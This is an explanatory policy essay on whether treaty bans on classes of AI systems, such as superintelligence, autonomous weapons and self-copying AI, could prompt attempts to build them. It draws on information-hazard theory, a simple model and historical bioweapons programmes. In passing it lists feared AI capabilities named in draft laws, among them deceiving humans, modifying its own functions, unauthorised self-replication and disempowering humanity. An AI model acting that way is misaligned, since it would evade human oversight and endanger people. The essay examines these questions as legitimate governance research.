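# Banning classes of AI systems by treaty, and whether a ban advertises what it forbids

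## What it means to ban a class of AI systems, and why the wording may carry a risk

A ban on a class of AI systems forbids people, companies or states from building, possessing or using any AI system of a certain kind. Legislators, scientists and campaign groups have proposed several such bans since 2025, and many want states to adopt them by treaty. Whoever writes a ban has to describe what it forbids, and the description may reach people who had never thought of such a system or taken it seriously. The Combating Terrorism Center's *Revisiting al-Qa`ida’s Anthrax Program* reproduces an April 1999 message in which Ayman al-Zawahiri, a leader of al-Qaeda, told a colleague that the group had noticed biological weapons only because its enemies kept warning about them.

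A treaty against some kind of AI might likewise prompt somebody to build it. The term "advertising effect" here means any increase in attempts to build something that comes from publicly forbidding it or warning of it. The effect is dangerous mainly when the warning reaches a capable actor, meaning a state, company, group or person with the means to build the forbidden thing.

### Treaties, norms and red lines

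A treaty is a written agreement between states under international law. It binds only the states that join it, and it usually reaches companies and individuals through the laws each member passes at home.

A norm is a shared expectation about conduct. It has no legal force, but those who break it lose reputation or cooperation. In July, Nobel laureates and other experts announced the *Rome Declaration for an Unarmed and Disarming Peace* (2026) (Clarke, 2026, *Nobel Laureates Call for Slowing AI, Nuclear Arms Races*). Its signatories hold that no organisation should start, and no government should allow, fully automated self-improvement of AI systems unless someone has the means to monitor and halt those systems. The declaration is not binding, and this position will become a norm only if developers and governments come to expect one another to follow it.

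A red line is a limit on AI behaviour, capability or use that its proposers say no one may ever cross. The term doesn't specify the kind of rule, so a red line can appear in a treaty, a national law or a company's own policy. The *Global Call for AI Red Lines* asks governments to reach an international agreement on "clear and verifiable red lines", with enforcement, by the end of 2026. More than 200 people signed it, including former heads of state and Nobel laureates. The Verge gave two examples of what they had in mind: AI should not impersonate a human being or replicate itself.

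A prohibition is a rule, in a treaty, law or norm, that forbids building, having or using something. Under a licence, an official examines each system and may permit it. A safety standard sets out how developers should do a permitted thing with care. The bill that US Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in September 2026 combines a prohibition with a licence. According to their summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, the bill would forbid anyone to develop or deploy superintelligence and would stop all work on advanced AI until a new federal agency has written rules for it. After that, developers of advanced systems would need federal approval to deploy them, according to ABC News' *Sen. Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence, create Dept. of AI* (2026).

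The difference between a prohibition and a standard is clearest in the *Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill*, a draft law for the United Kingdom by ControlAI, a group that campaigns for a ban on superintelligence. Under the bill, deliberately working towards superintelligence is an offence even if the work is done carefully, and an accused developer cannot argue in defence that the work followed a code of practice or was meant to do good.

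A prohibition can be temporary. The statement in the Future of Life Institute's *Prominent scientists, faith leaders, policymakers and artists call for a prohibition* (2025) sets two conditions for lifting a ban on superintelligence: broad scientific agreement that developers will build it safely and controllably, and strong public support.

These differences affect the wording. A standard mostly describes safe conduct, and a licensing office can review a developer's plans in private. A prohibition has to define publicly what everybody must avoid, and heavy penalties make precision more important. The bill from Sanders and Casar allows up to 20 years in prison, and ControlAI's draft allows a life sentence. People facing such penalties need to be able to tell what is illegal.

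Those calling for a ban on superintelligence in 2026 include Sanders and Casar, as well as Andrea Miotti, the founder of ControlAI, in *We Need an International Treaty to Ban Superintelligence* (2026). More than 70 British MPs and peers also asked for one in a letter to the prime minister, described in Stan's *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no* (2026). For autonomous weapons, governments are among those asking for a ban. Stop Killer Robots, in *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*, counted 98 states that backed a binding agreement at a UN conference in Geneva in November. The conference gave no mandate to negotiate one, which Jurist's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) attributes to opposition from the United States and Russia.

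### What a "class of AI systems" can mean

A chemist can identify a banned compound by its structure, but a trained AI model has no visible feature that shows which of its abilities are dangerous. The same model may both draft letters and find security holes. Treaty drafters therefore have to define a class of AI systems in some other way, and their definitions differ considerably.

The most ambitious proposals would ban superintelligence, AI that far exceeds human ability across nearly all intellectual tasks, but they disagree about which systems count. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) defines it as AI that is "substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks". Sanders and Casar set a much lower threshold. They include any system that matches human performance across a broad range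 of tasks, or that someone could easily modify to do so, and separately any system able to plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity. ControlAI's draft defines superintelligence without reference to human intelligence, as an AI system that can seriously damage the security of the United Kingdom because it can neutralise, displace or get round the armed forces, the government, the intelligence services or the police.

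These definitions differ enough to matter. A system that beat every human expert at everything except one kind of reasoning would fall outside the class that Scher and colleagues describe but well inside the American one, as would many weaker systems.

Autonomous weapons are a different kind of class. They are defined by their ability to select and attack targets without a human operator, however intelligent the machine is. A crude device can qualify, while a sophisticated one does not if a soldier has to approve each strike, even if it uses the same targeting software as an autonomous weapon.

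Systems that copy themselves are a class defined by a single behaviour, but that behaviour is hard to put into a rule. Computers routinely copy software, so a workable rule would have to single out copying that no person asked for or authorised.

A ban on superintelligence has failed by the time a system is plainly superintelligent, so drafters also name abilities that would appear shortly beforehand, which they call precursors. In Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026), Casar's examples from the American bill are a system's capacity to help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, deceive humans and modify its own functions. ControlAI's draft names four skills: breaking into computer systems, manipulating people, acquiring money and developing high-risk technology. These lists turn a general fear into a set of forbidden capabilities, which are things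 an AI system must not be able to do under a prohibition.

Critics complain that such lists are still too loose. Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026) points to the first of the six traits in the American bill, the capacity "to automate or greatly accelerate" AI research and development. The sponsors had announced that today's models can automate research, so by their own account the bill would outlaw systems that leading companies have already built. The objection has merit, and the natural answer is a tighter definition, which means more detail.

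Inspectors also need a ban to be specific, because they can verify it only if they know what to test for. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher et al., 2026), the version of the agreement published the following year, would even have states stop research that endangers verification. ControlAI's draft would also require a minister, before regulating the four skills, to lay before Parliament an account of how developers might improve them.

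Detailed wording in a ban helps honest developers comply and officials check that they do. Every other reader can also learn from it which abilities the experts fear most.

### Information hazards

The philosopher Nick Bostrom's *Information Hazards* (2011) supplied the usual vocabulary for this problem. Bostrom defined an information hazard as a risk that arises when true information spreads, or might spread, and either causes harm or enables someone to cause it. He excluded false information because he thought its dangers were obvious. He also excluded orders, such as a dictator's command to invade, because the harm they do does not come from anything the listeners learn.

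Bostrom then sorted these hazards by the form the information takes. A data hazard comes from specific details, such as the genetic sequence of a lethal pathogen or a blueprint for a thermonuclear weapon. An idea hazard comes from a general idea, even without such details. For example, the idea of using nuclear fission to make a bomb may be all the guidance a well-prepared developer needs to work out the rest. He added that sometimes showing that something is possible is enough, because others then know their own efforts can succeed.

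An attention hazard arises even when the idea and the data are already public. Bostrom gives the example of a country that focuses its defensive planning and public debate on viral attacks. An adversary may conclude that viral weapons are more promising than conventional explosives or chemical weapons. The better the defenders identify their worst vulnerabilities, the more their conclusions help an enemy. Bostrom therefore rejected the common assumption that further discussion of a published idea can do no harm.

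A treaty on AI would rarely create a data hazard, because a clause banning AI systems that automate AI research would not explain how to build them. It could create an idea hazard if the drafters named an ability that outsiders had not yet thought of. But most of the abilities in current proposals have been publicly debated for years, so an attention hazard is more likely than an idea hazard.

The attention hazard rests on Bostrom's observation that there are countless ways of doing harm, so an adversary faces a "vast search task" in finding the one that suits its goals. A warning that singles out a few especially potent ways narrows that search.

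As an invented example, suppose a group has the time and money to investigate five of a hundred avenues, and only one of the hundred would serve its purpose. If it chooses blindly, it has a 5% chance of finding that one. If a public warning narrows the hundred to ten that include the useful one, the chance rises to 50%. But if the group then has only a 1% chance of carrying the project through, the warning raises its overall chance of success from 0.05% to 0.5%, which is ten times higher but still small. And if the experts behind the warning are wrong and the useful avenue is not among the ten, a group that trusts them will waste all five tries.

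The argument applies more to some readers of an AI treaty than to others. Bostrom's adversary already wants to do harm and lacks only a good method. Companies and governments that build powerful AI mostly want profit or advantage, and many chose their direction long ago. The week Sanders and Casar published their bill, President Trump declared that "whoever wins superintelligence wins", Roll Call reported. A treaty containing the word "superintelligence" would hardly have given the US government a new idea. But a small company or a criminal group might learn a great deal from a narrower phrase that named an ability whose importance few people had noticed.

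Saying nothing also carries a risk. Bostrom warned that clumsy attempts to suppress discussion often backfire, because an adversary who discovers that someone is hiding an idea may infer that it is valuable and put more effort into it. His example is *Spycatcher*, a memoir by Peter Wright that he called rather dull, which became a bestseller in the 1980s after Margaret Thatcher tried to ban it. Treaty drafters could make a similar mistake by adding a secret annex that everyone knows exists, or by leaving a conspicuous gap in an otherwise thorough list. Bostrom's warning is about clumsy attempts, so discretion that nobody notices might still work, but a rule that binds many states and companies is hard to keep quiet.

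None of this establishes how often the harm occurs. Bostrom's typology gives good reason to think that an advertising effect is possible, but it includes no estimate of the effect's size. He catalogued the ways information can hurt people and expressly left aside how common and serious those harms are, and how they compare with the benefits of spreading knowledge.

A drafter therefore first needs to know whether naming a thing causes attempts to build it. An attempt that follows a warning is weak evidence of this, because the same people might have tried anyway, and attempts that the warning discouraged leave hardly any trace. If naming does sometimes cause attempts, the drafter also needs to know which readers respond, what they knew beforehand, and whether they lacked ideas or means. Finally, the drafter needs to know what can be done about the risk while keeping the rule clear enough for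 developers to obey and inspectors to enforce.

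## How naming a forbidden capability could raise or lower the number of attempts

A ban gives readers information that can prompt them to attempt what it forbids, but it also creates penalties and obstacles that can prevent an attempt. A single clause may have both effects, even on the same reader.

### Routes to more attempts

A ban tells some readers for the first time that the forbidden capability is conceivable and that serious people expect someone to build it. They can act on this only if they already have everything else they need, including skilled engineers, computing power and a motive, and groups that well equipped have usually had the idea too. *Information Hazards in Biotechnology* (Lewis, Millett and colleagues, 2018) explains that if the likely wrongdoers are few and highly sophisticated, scientists can share an easily discovered hazard widely, because those few probably know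 it or would soon find it. If the likely wrongdoers are many and unsophisticated, publishing even an easy insight is risky, because a lot of them would never have had it on their own.

By that reasoning, the danger comes mainly from less expert groups that could still afford to act. Such groups may become more numerous. Lewis and colleagues point out that information can become more hazardous when the technique it relies on becomes cheap.

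Many more readers know the idea but have never singled it out. A ban shortens their search by drawing attention to it, which Bostrom calls an attention hazard. This affects readers who have a general aim, such as causing harm or gaining an edge, and are still free to choose how to pursue it. A company that has committed its whole budget to one line of research gains little from the hint. Drafters could also shorten the search before any ban exists by quarreling publicly over whether to leave a capability out of the treaty. Lewis and colleagues warn that a loud dispute over whether scientists should have released a finding spreads the finding further and shows bad actors which approaches experts consider especially dangerous.

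People who know of a capability but doubt that it is worth pursuing may take a ban as evidence that it works. The history of arms control supports this inference only in part. CNAS's *Artificial Intelligence and Arms Control* (2022), a think tank's review of past attempts to restrict weapons, found that many successful bans cover weapons that are not very effective, because states keep the ones that give them a decisive advantage. A treaty that every major power has signed may therefore suggest that none of them considered the weapon very useful. When powerful governments resist a ban that campaigners demand, as with superintelligence, their resistance suggests that they think the capability is valuable.

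A treaty that specifies how much capability superintelligence requires might encourage a leading country to race for it, if that country believed the drafters knew where the threshold lay. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) models countries that choose between pausing and racing towards superintelligence. In that model, certainty about the capability required might encourage a confident front-runner to race, while uncertainty leaves neither side sure of winning.

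Schumpe, Bélanger and colleagues (2018) argue in *Counterfinality* that consumers expect a product to do its job better when it harms another of their goals. They showed 49 students a mouthwash label, and half saw a version disclosing that the mouthwash burned. Those students thought the mouthwash was more harmful, and the more harmful they thought it was, the more effective they expected it to be. A dangerous AI system might look powerful for the same reason, though judging a mouthwash is very different from deciding to spend billions on a forbidden project.

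Hiding the capability may not prevent the inference either, as Bostrom warned. *The Secrecy Heuristic* (Travers, Van Boven and Judd, 2014) reports three experiments on US foreign policy in which people gave secret information more weight than public information and rated a government document more highly if they believed it was secret.

Readers of a ban may also conclude that a rival must be building the forbidden system, since governments seldom ban a system that nobody is close to making. This matters only to a state or company whose own programme is near enough to the front to catch up. *When Safety Warnings Accelerate Rivals* (Ding, 2026) models the problem for warnings from AI companies. A laboratory has verified evidence of a dangerous capability and decides whether to publish it. Publishing lets others prepare defences. It also shows a competitor that the danger is real, which makes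 rushing riskier, and that the laboratory is probably ahead, because advanced projects produce dangerous findings more often. The competitor speeds up only if it thinks the laboratory is likely enough to be ahead.

In Ding's numerical example, 70% of laboratories with such evidence are advanced, and the competitor speeds up if it thinks the chance that a laboratory is advanced is at least 60%. If all these laboratories published, it would speed up after every warning. But advanced laboratories lose the most when a competitor speeds up, so they keep quiet more often, which makes a published warning weaker evidence of a lead. With a moderate reward for publishing, the competitor speeds up after 61% of warnings, and the risk of an accident still falls slightly because of the defences. With a larger reward, it speeds up every time, and the risk rises. When Ding gave laboratories the option of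 informing defenders confidentially, the competitor sped up after 8% of public warnings in the moderate case, instead of 61%.

A treaty proposal usually rests on public argument rather than one laboratory's private evidence, so readers can infer less from it about who is ahead. The treaty would also restrain the leader along with everyone else. An inference about who is ahead is most plausible when a state with an advanced programme suddenly asks for a ban on a specific capability.

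Some evidence suggests that developers respond to signs of a rival's progress. According to Ding, OpenAI reported that it began a targeted effort on the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about fluid flow, within days of hearing rumours of a breakthrough elsewhere. Those rumours were about a success, however, and did not warn of danger. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), pairs of participants competed in a game where risky moves brought faster progress, and falling behind led them to take more risks. Readers of a ban who wrongly believe they are behind might do the same.

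Developers also learn from a draft ban how long their work will remain legal, and those whose projects are nearly complete may hurry to finish in time. *Some of the ways the IABIED plan can backfire*, a post on the forum LessWrong, raises this objection to the ban proposed in the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. It argues that once a ban looks likely, some AI organisations will fear it as much as they fear a competitor's victory, and will race harder.

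The Arms Control Association's *The Nuclear Testing Tally* lists 55 nuclear test explosions in 1957, 116 in 1958, when a moratorium was approaching, and none in 1959. More recently, Nikkei Asia's *ByteDance, Alibaba, and Tencent stockpile billions worth of Nvidia chips* reported that the three companies had asked for about a million AI chips, roughly a year's supply, because they expected new US export controls.

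In both cases, those who hurried could keep the test data or chips they gained. Developers have less reason to rush if the ban also covers possession, because a system finished the day before the ban takes effect would become illegal the day after. Many rushed attempts would also have happened later anyway. A rush does more harm if the hurried work is less careful, or if the developers would otherwise have given up.

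Some people want a thing more because it is forbidden, a reaction psychologists call reactance. In the experiment in *Legitimate vs. illegitimate restrictions*, people facing a restriction scored well above a control group on a measure of reactance, and a legitimate restriction provoked about as much as an illegitimate one. So a ban may provoke reactance even when there are good reasons for it. Such people need to learn only that a system is banned, but they must also have the means to build it and little fear of punishment. States and large companies rarely risk punishment out of defiance, but hobbyists and people who think the ban is wrong might. One commenter on *Some of the ways the IABIED plan can backfire* expects ideological rebellions, perhaps covert, because people disagree so sharply about AI safety.

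A ban may also contain technical detail that helps a reader who has the idea and the desire but lacks some of the know-how. Lewis and colleagues compare dangerous knowledge to a puzzle, in which a piece is less hazardous when many others are still unknown, and the piece that is hardest to discover is the most hazardous. A list of forbidden training methods might count as a piece, as might a test that shows developers how close they are to the forbidden capability.

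Such detail can build up after a treaty is signed. *Article VIII*, part of a draft treaty on the website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, would have officials clarify which research the treaty restricts and answer questions about the boundaries. If they published their answers, the rule would become clearer to honest researchers and to everyone else. According to *Inoculating science against potential pandemics and information hazards*, even repeating public information has a downside, because each citation helps make dangerous details easy to find.

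### Routes to fewer attempts

Penalties deter people who are within a court's reach and expect to get caught. The bill from Sanders and Casar sets a maximum of twenty years in prison, which is a serious threat to an engineer in California but a very small one to a foreign government. States worry more about how other states will respond. CNAS concluded that armies in wartime hold back because they fear the enemy will respond in kind, not because they fear international disapproval.

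Disapproval can still help to get a ban adopted, because states are more willing to give up a weapon that people regard as horrible. Old taboos also carry over to new weapons. According to CNAS, ancient prohibitions on poison probably helped the modern bans on chemical and biological weapons. People cannot condemn something they have never heard of, but its name can be short and contain almost no technical detail. CNAS found that agreements with a simple focal point, such as "no gas", work better than ambiguous ones because every state knows what the others expect.

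A ban can also deprive a project of staff and money. *Article VIII* would forbid states to assist banned research by funding, hosting, supervising, teaching or publishing it. A company that went ahead anyway would have to find engineers and investors willing to break the law. This would affect large, open projects most and would hardly affect a hobbyist with no employees or investors. *Some of the ways the IABIED plan can backfire* argues that an underground laboratory with little chance against today's leaders might win once those leaders had stopped. A ban could then reduce the number of attempts, but the remaining ones would be made by worse people.

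States can also control a chokepoint, a scarce input such as enriched uranium or advanced chips, without describing the finished product. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* proposes that only member states be allowed to own or operate AI chips and factories that might lead to superintelligence if nobody supervised them. Such controls work even on people who feel no stigma and fear no court, provided they cannot get the input elsewhere, which is hard to ensure. Nikkei Asia reported that, besides stockpiling, Chinese companies were looking for ways to buy Nvidia chips outside China.

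Detection makes the other measures credible. Naming the capability in a ban helps inspectors, intelligence agencies and employees who might report a breach, but some kinds of detection don't require a description of it. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) suggests that a secret data centre would become much less likely if world powers tracked the location of all AI chips. It also raises the possibility of an international ban on putting data centres in bunkers or on submarines.

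Assurance works on those who would rather not build a banned system but fear that a rival will. At the World Economic Forum in January 2026, Google DeepMind's chief executive, Demis Hassabis, said he thought he would support a pause if he knew that every competitor would pause too. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, agreed but said that an enforceable agreement would be very hard to reach. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models this situation with two firms. Each earns more by staying ahead, but every advance raises the risk of a disaster that would end both firms' profits. While the risk is low, each firm continues whatever the other does. Once the risk is high enough, each prefers to stop, but only if the other stops too.

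If each firm can see immediately that the other has stopped, the race ends at or before a definite point. If they find out slowly, both may keep going until disaster strikes, because neither can count on the other to follow in time. Firms that think their rival may well be the kind that never stops will race until disaster, while firms that trust each other a great deal almost never do.

Faster monitoring can do harm when trust is moderate. A firm that expects to learn quickly whether its rival has stopped has a reason to wait for that confirmation before stopping itself, and if both firms wait, neither stops.

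Naming a forbidden capability helps rivals assure each other that they have stopped pursuing it, because they cannot confirm this until they agree on what the ban covers. The agreement can then restrain companies and states that have known about the idea for years, but it may still fail. When the heads of rival AI companies called for restraint in September 2026, Martin warned in *Why AI’s Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint* that their competing incentives could make a slowdown unlikely.

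### A simple model

A small calculation can show how these effects combine. It is only an illustration, and nobody has measured the numbers in it.

Suppose there are N capable actors. A share k of them already have the idea, and each of those tries to build the thing with probability t. If no one names the capability, the expected number of attempts is

N × k × t

Naming the capability raises the share with the idea from k to k'. It also changes the chance that an actor with the idea will try. A factor v, greater than 1, represents how much more valuable the ban makes the thing look, and a factor d, less than 1, represents how much the ban deters. The expected number of attempts becomes

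N × k' × t × v × d

N and t appear in both expressions, so they cancel when one compares them. Naming therefore reduces the number of attempts when

k' × v × d < k

A new idea or a shorter search raises k'. Believing that the capability works or that rivals are building it raises v, as do the approaching deadline and the appeal of breaking a rule. Penalties, stigma, lost staff and funding, controls on inputs, detection and assurance all lower d.

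Suppose 20 actors (N = 20) would each have a 10% chance of trying once they had the idea (t = 0.1). A ban gives all of them the idea (k' = 1) and raises the chance of trying by a tenth because the capability now looks more valuable (v = 1.1), but deterrence then cuts that chance by 40% (d = 0.6). The expected number of attempts after the ban is 20 × 1 × 0.1 × 1.1 × 0.6 = 1.32, regardless of how many actors already had the idea.

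If 18 of the 20 actors already had the idea (k = 0.9), the expected number of attempts without the ban was 1.8, and naming the capability in a ban prevents about half an attempt. If only four had it (k = 0.2), the expected number was 0.4, and the ban more than triples it. The two effects balance at k = 0.66, so the ban slightly reduces the expected number of attempts if 14 actors already had the idea and slightly increases it if 13 did.

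How much a ban must deter also depends heavily on k. If 18 actors already have the idea, the ban reduces attempts as long as it deters more than about 18% of them. If only four have it, the ban must deter more than about 82%, which would be difficult for any law. Making the capability look valuable matters less when the idea is widespread. With k = 0.9 and the same deterrence, v would have to reach 1.5 before the ban stopped reducing attempts.

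Drafters may also be able to keep k' low. Suppose again that four actors have the idea, with v and d as before. The ban still reduces attempts if publishing it gives the idea to no more than two others, for a total of six of the 20. Whether the wording can achieve that depends on how much detail the drafters include.

### What the model leaves out

The model counts attempts, whether or not they succeed. Technical detail in a ban might add few attempts but make each more likely to succeed. A shortage of staff or chips might make most attempts fail without changing their number.

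It also ignores the size of the harm. Ten attempts to build a crude autonomous weapon may do less damage than one attempt to build superintelligence. When one attempt could be catastrophic, the chance of at least one attempt matters more than the average number of attempts. If the 20 actors decide independently, naming the capability lowers that chance from 85% to 74% when 18 already have the idea, and raises it from 34% to 74% when four do. Real actors do not decide independently, because one company's attempt may provoke another's.

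Ideas also spread without a treaty. Suppose t is the chance of trying in a given year and, without a ban, the share of actors with the idea rises from 0.2 in the first year to 0.55 in the second and 0.9 from the third onwards. Silence would produce 0.4 attempts in the first year, 1.1 in the second and 1.8 in each later year, against 1.32 a year under an immediate ban. Silence therefore leads to slightly fewer attempts than the ban over four years (5.1 against 5.28), but more over five (6.9 against 6.6). The best course in this example is to say nothing for two years and then impose the ban, which gives 5.46 attempts over five years. In practice, drafters would struggle to time this well because they cannot tell how many people have had an idea that nobody is discussing.

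In the model, all actors are alike, but a ban affects them very differently. States have little to fear from courts but care what their rivals are doing, so assurance that rivals are complying matters most to them. Companies need investors, staff and chips, and a law can cut off all three. Terrorist groups may find stigma attractive, and they gain the most if a ban shortens the search for a dangerous capability. Hobbyists are the most likely to enjoy breaking a rule but usually the least able to build anything dangerous.

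An average can hide these differences. Suppose five large companies all have the idea, 15 small groups do not, and any actor with the idea has a 10% chance of attempting it. A ban then gives everyone the idea and raises its appeal by a tenth, as before, but deters 70% of attempts by companies and only 10% of attempts by small groups. Expected attempts more than triple, from 0.5 to 1.65, but if companies succeed in half their attempts and small groups in one in a hundred, expected successes fall from 0.25 to about 0.1. The ban would do harm overall only if a success by a small group were more than about 11 times as damaging as a success by a company.

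## What happened after weapons were banned or warned about

Three historical cases seem to show the advertising effect. A Japanese army doctor took up germ warfare at about the time a treaty outlawed it. The Soviet Union greatly expanded its germ weapons programme at about the time it signed another treaty. Al-Qaeda started a small programme after American officials had repeatedly warned about such weapons. All three also had other reasons to act.

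### Shiro Ishii and the Geneva Protocol

The Geneva Protocol of 1925 banned the use of poison gas and germ weapons in war, but not their development. Shiro Ishii later founded Unit 731, the secret Japanese army unit in occupied Manchuria that killed prisoners in experiments and spread disease in Chinese cities. According to a popular story, Ishii reasoned that germ weapons must be effective because states had bothered to ban them.

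The evidence for the story is thin. Tsuneishi (2005), in *Unit 731 and the Japanese Imperial Army's Biological Warfare Program*, writes only that "it is said" that Ishii became convinced of the need for biological weapons when states signed the Protocol. Tsuneishi is Japan's leading specialist on the subject, but he cites no document or witness for this claim.

The sentence also claims less than the popular story does. Ishii could have thought germ weapons necessary because he expected other countries to break the Protocol. Retellings such as Pacific Atrocities Education's *Imperial Japan's Chemical Warfare Development Program* state as fact that Ishii saw an advantage for Japan in a weapon the whole world was willing to outlaw. They are more definite than the sentence but add no source, so the popular story deserves little weight.

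The dates are consistent with Ishii getting the idea of germ warfare from the 1925 Geneva Protocol. Harris reports in *Japanese Biomedical Experimentation During the World-War-II Era* that by 1926, when Ishii was finishing a doctorate in microbiology, he already considered germs the weapon of the future. But he could have got the idea elsewhere. German agents had infected horses and mules during the First World War, and *The 1925 Geneva Protocol* (2025) describes how germ warfare entered the League of Nations' technical discussions of disarmament. The Protocol may have shown Ishii that governments took such weapons seriously, but it is unlikely to be how he first learned of them.

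Harris's explanation of the programme's rise does not depend on the Protocol. Ishii was ambitious, a gifted persuader and a member of several ultranationalist secret societies. He had powerful patrons, including a former army surgeon general and a war minister, and Japan's seizure of Manchuria gave him a place to work in secret. His research laboratory in Tokyo opened in 1932, seven years after the Protocol, and by the end of 1939 his network had a staff of 10,045, according to Tsuneishi. Whatever first convinced Ishii, a programme that large needed an army willing to pay for it.

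*The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today's Russia* (Zilinskas, 2016) traces the Soviet germ weapons programme, ordered in 1928, to Russia's experience of disease and gas attacks in war. Disease had caused more Russian casualties than weapons had in three successive wars, and German gas attacks had persuaded the new government to build up a chemical arsenal. The head of the Red Army's chemical agency set up a small germ laboratory and then recommended a full programme. Because the order came only three years after the Protocol, the date alone could suggest that the Protocol prompted this programme too.

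If Ishii inferred that germ weapons worked well, he was largely wrong. In 1941 he told a superior that spreading disease deliberately was "not as easy as some people think, and as I once thought". Tsuneishi reports that a campaign the following year caused more than 10,000 casualties among Japan's own soldiers, after which the army's general staff lost confidence in the weapons. Even so, Ishii's network had by then killed hundreds of prisoners in its laboratories.

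### The Soviet Union and the Biological Weapons Convention

In April 1972, the Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention, which bans germ weapons altogether. It then spent nearly two decades building what Zilinskas describes as by far the world's largest and most sophisticated germ weapons programme. The programme genetically engineered dangerous microbes.

Zilinskas dates the Soviet decision to expand to between 1969 and 1971, so the treaty's signing cannot have caused it. The debate about a treaty might have, since it was under way in those years. Leitenberg recounts in *The Biological Weapons Program of the Soviet Union* that President Nixon ended the American programme in November 1969 and that Moscow opposed a British proposal for a treaty until 1971. But the Soviet government had already run a germ weapons programme for four decades, so it did not need the debate to draw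 its attention to the subject.

Zilinskas lists six factors behind the decision. The Soviet Union already had weapons institutes whose leaders wanted to modernise them, and a civilian biotechnology industry that could serve as cover. Its generals tried to match any new Western technology and were preparing for war with both the United States and China. They also had good reason to expect they could keep the programme secret.

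The remaining factor was money for science. Soviet biology lagged behind the West, and Yuri Ovchinnikov, a biochemist who advised the Politburo, saw that weapons work could fund the effort to catch up. He reportedly said that the party would never fund ten new drugs, "but offer one weapon and you'll get full support". The remark may be apocryphal, but almost all the former weapons scientists who spoke to Zilinskas and his co-author Milton Leitenberg said that Ovchinnikov had done the most to win political backing.

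The ban does not appear among these causes, but it probably affected the programme in two ways. It made secrecy essential, and officials classified the work more highly than nuclear weapons. It also made cheating more rewarding, because a rival that has disarmed is easier to surprise. Zilinskas concludes that Soviet planners wanted weapons their adversaries did not know about and so could not defend against. This second effect comes from other states obeying a ban, so it would arise however vaguely the drafters described the weapon.

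Many people in the Soviet programme believed, or at least heard, that the United States was cheating. In August 1972 the Soviet health minister toured former American weapons laboratories that were becoming cancer research centres, and complained that the visit was superficial. Former weapons scientists told Zilinskas and Leitenberg that they had all attended KGB briefings where officers said the Americans were still developing germ weapons and the Soviet Union had to do the same.

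Some of the scientists thought these briefings crude. Zilinskas believes that the most senior intelligence officials would have known that the American programme had ended, and he notes that military intelligence often exaggerated American capabilities, which helped the armed forces win funding. Some officials probably did believe that the programme continued, while others probably found the claim useful.

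The United States may have encouraged the Soviet germ weapons programme. American intelligence used several channels to feed the Soviets false reports of a hidden American programme, including Dmitri Polyakov, a Soviet military intelligence officer who secretly worked for the Americans. Garthoff (2000), in *Polyakov's Run*, asked whether this deception had been too clever, and noted that the Soviet leadership stepped up its own work in January 1973, at about the time such reports were arriving.

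Leitenberg and Zilinskas call the deception "a horrendous mistake", according to Federation of American Scientists' *The History of the Soviet Biological Weapons Program*, a summary of their book. They think it may have reinforced an existing belief that the United States had never stopped its own program. Bangor Daily News' *Book details Soviet plans for germ warfare* (2012) reports the stronger suggestion that it may have led to a massive expansion of Soviet work on anthrax. When Zilinskas listed his six factors four years later, he did not include the deception.

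The Soviet government documents from the time could settle the matter, but they are still secret. The scientists who talked were not senior enough to know why the leadership made its decision. On the available evidence, the deception probably strengthened the case for a programme that already had powerful supporters.

If the belief in American cheating did matter, the Soviet Union was responding to what it thought a rival was doing, which it could not have learned from the wording of the ban. The Convention provided no inspections that might have corrected the mistake, so it failed mainly because it could not assure the Soviet Union that the United States was complying.

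### Al-Zawahiri's message

On 15 April 1999, Ayman al-Zawahiri wrote a message to Muhammad Atif, the head of al-Qaeda's military committee. It is much stronger evidence than the story about Ishii, because al-Zawahiri explained his own thinking in private, just before the programme began. The message became known after a journalist bought two computers in Kabul following the American invasion of Afghanistan.

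Al-Zawahiri had been reading a book on germ and chemical weapons and was passing on what he had learned. He told Atif that their enemies had been thinking about such weapons since before the First World War, and that al-Qaeda had noticed them only because those enemies kept saying how easily anyone could make them from readily available materials. He thought the weapons were as destructive as nuclear ones and hard to defend against, and he advised finding a specialist as the fastest and cheapest way to begin.

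The two men started the programme, code-named "Yogurt", the next month with a budget of $2,000 to $4,000. According to the Combating Terrorism Center, a Pakistani microbiologist, Abdur Rauf Ahmed, travelled to Europe for al-Qaeda but failed to obtain a dangerous strain of anthrax and complained that he was short of money. Al-Zawahiri dropped him in 2000. His successor, Yazid Sufaat, had only a bachelor's degree, and the American invasion in October 2001 forced al-Qaeda to abandon its laboratory.

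Leitenberg (2005), in *Assessing the Biological Weapons and Bioterrorism Threat*, adds that the programme seems to have first spent money on trying to make a chemical weapon, which al-Zawahiri later dismissed as a waste of effort and money. Leitenberg found no sign that al-Qaeda ever obtained a dangerous microbe. Harmouch (2025), in *Al-Qaeda and WMD Terrorism*, disagrees, writing that Ahmed and Sufaat obtained strains of anthrax and that only the invasion stopped them. A US presidential commission also judged the programme more advanced than analysts had thought, but acknowledged doubts about the reliability of some of its reports. The case that al-Qaeda came close to a weapon is therefore weak.

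The message is a close match for what Bostrom calls an attention hazard. The information had been in libraries for decades, but the warnings prompted al-Zawahiri to look for it. They also misled him, because al-Qaeda did not find such weapons simple to make. A warning that stressed how often well-funded programmes had failed might have interested him much less.

When he wrote, there were already two treaties against germ weapons. The Geneva Protocol was 74 years old and the Biological Weapons Convention had been in force for 24 years, but he credited neither with drawing al-Qaeda's attention to the weapons. The message is therefore evidence about the effect of repeated public warnings, and it slightly weakens the idea that a treaty's text draws groups like al-Qaeda to the weapons it bans. This is only partly reassuring for people who want a new treaty, because they usually have to campaign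 for it in public, which can mean repeating such warnings.

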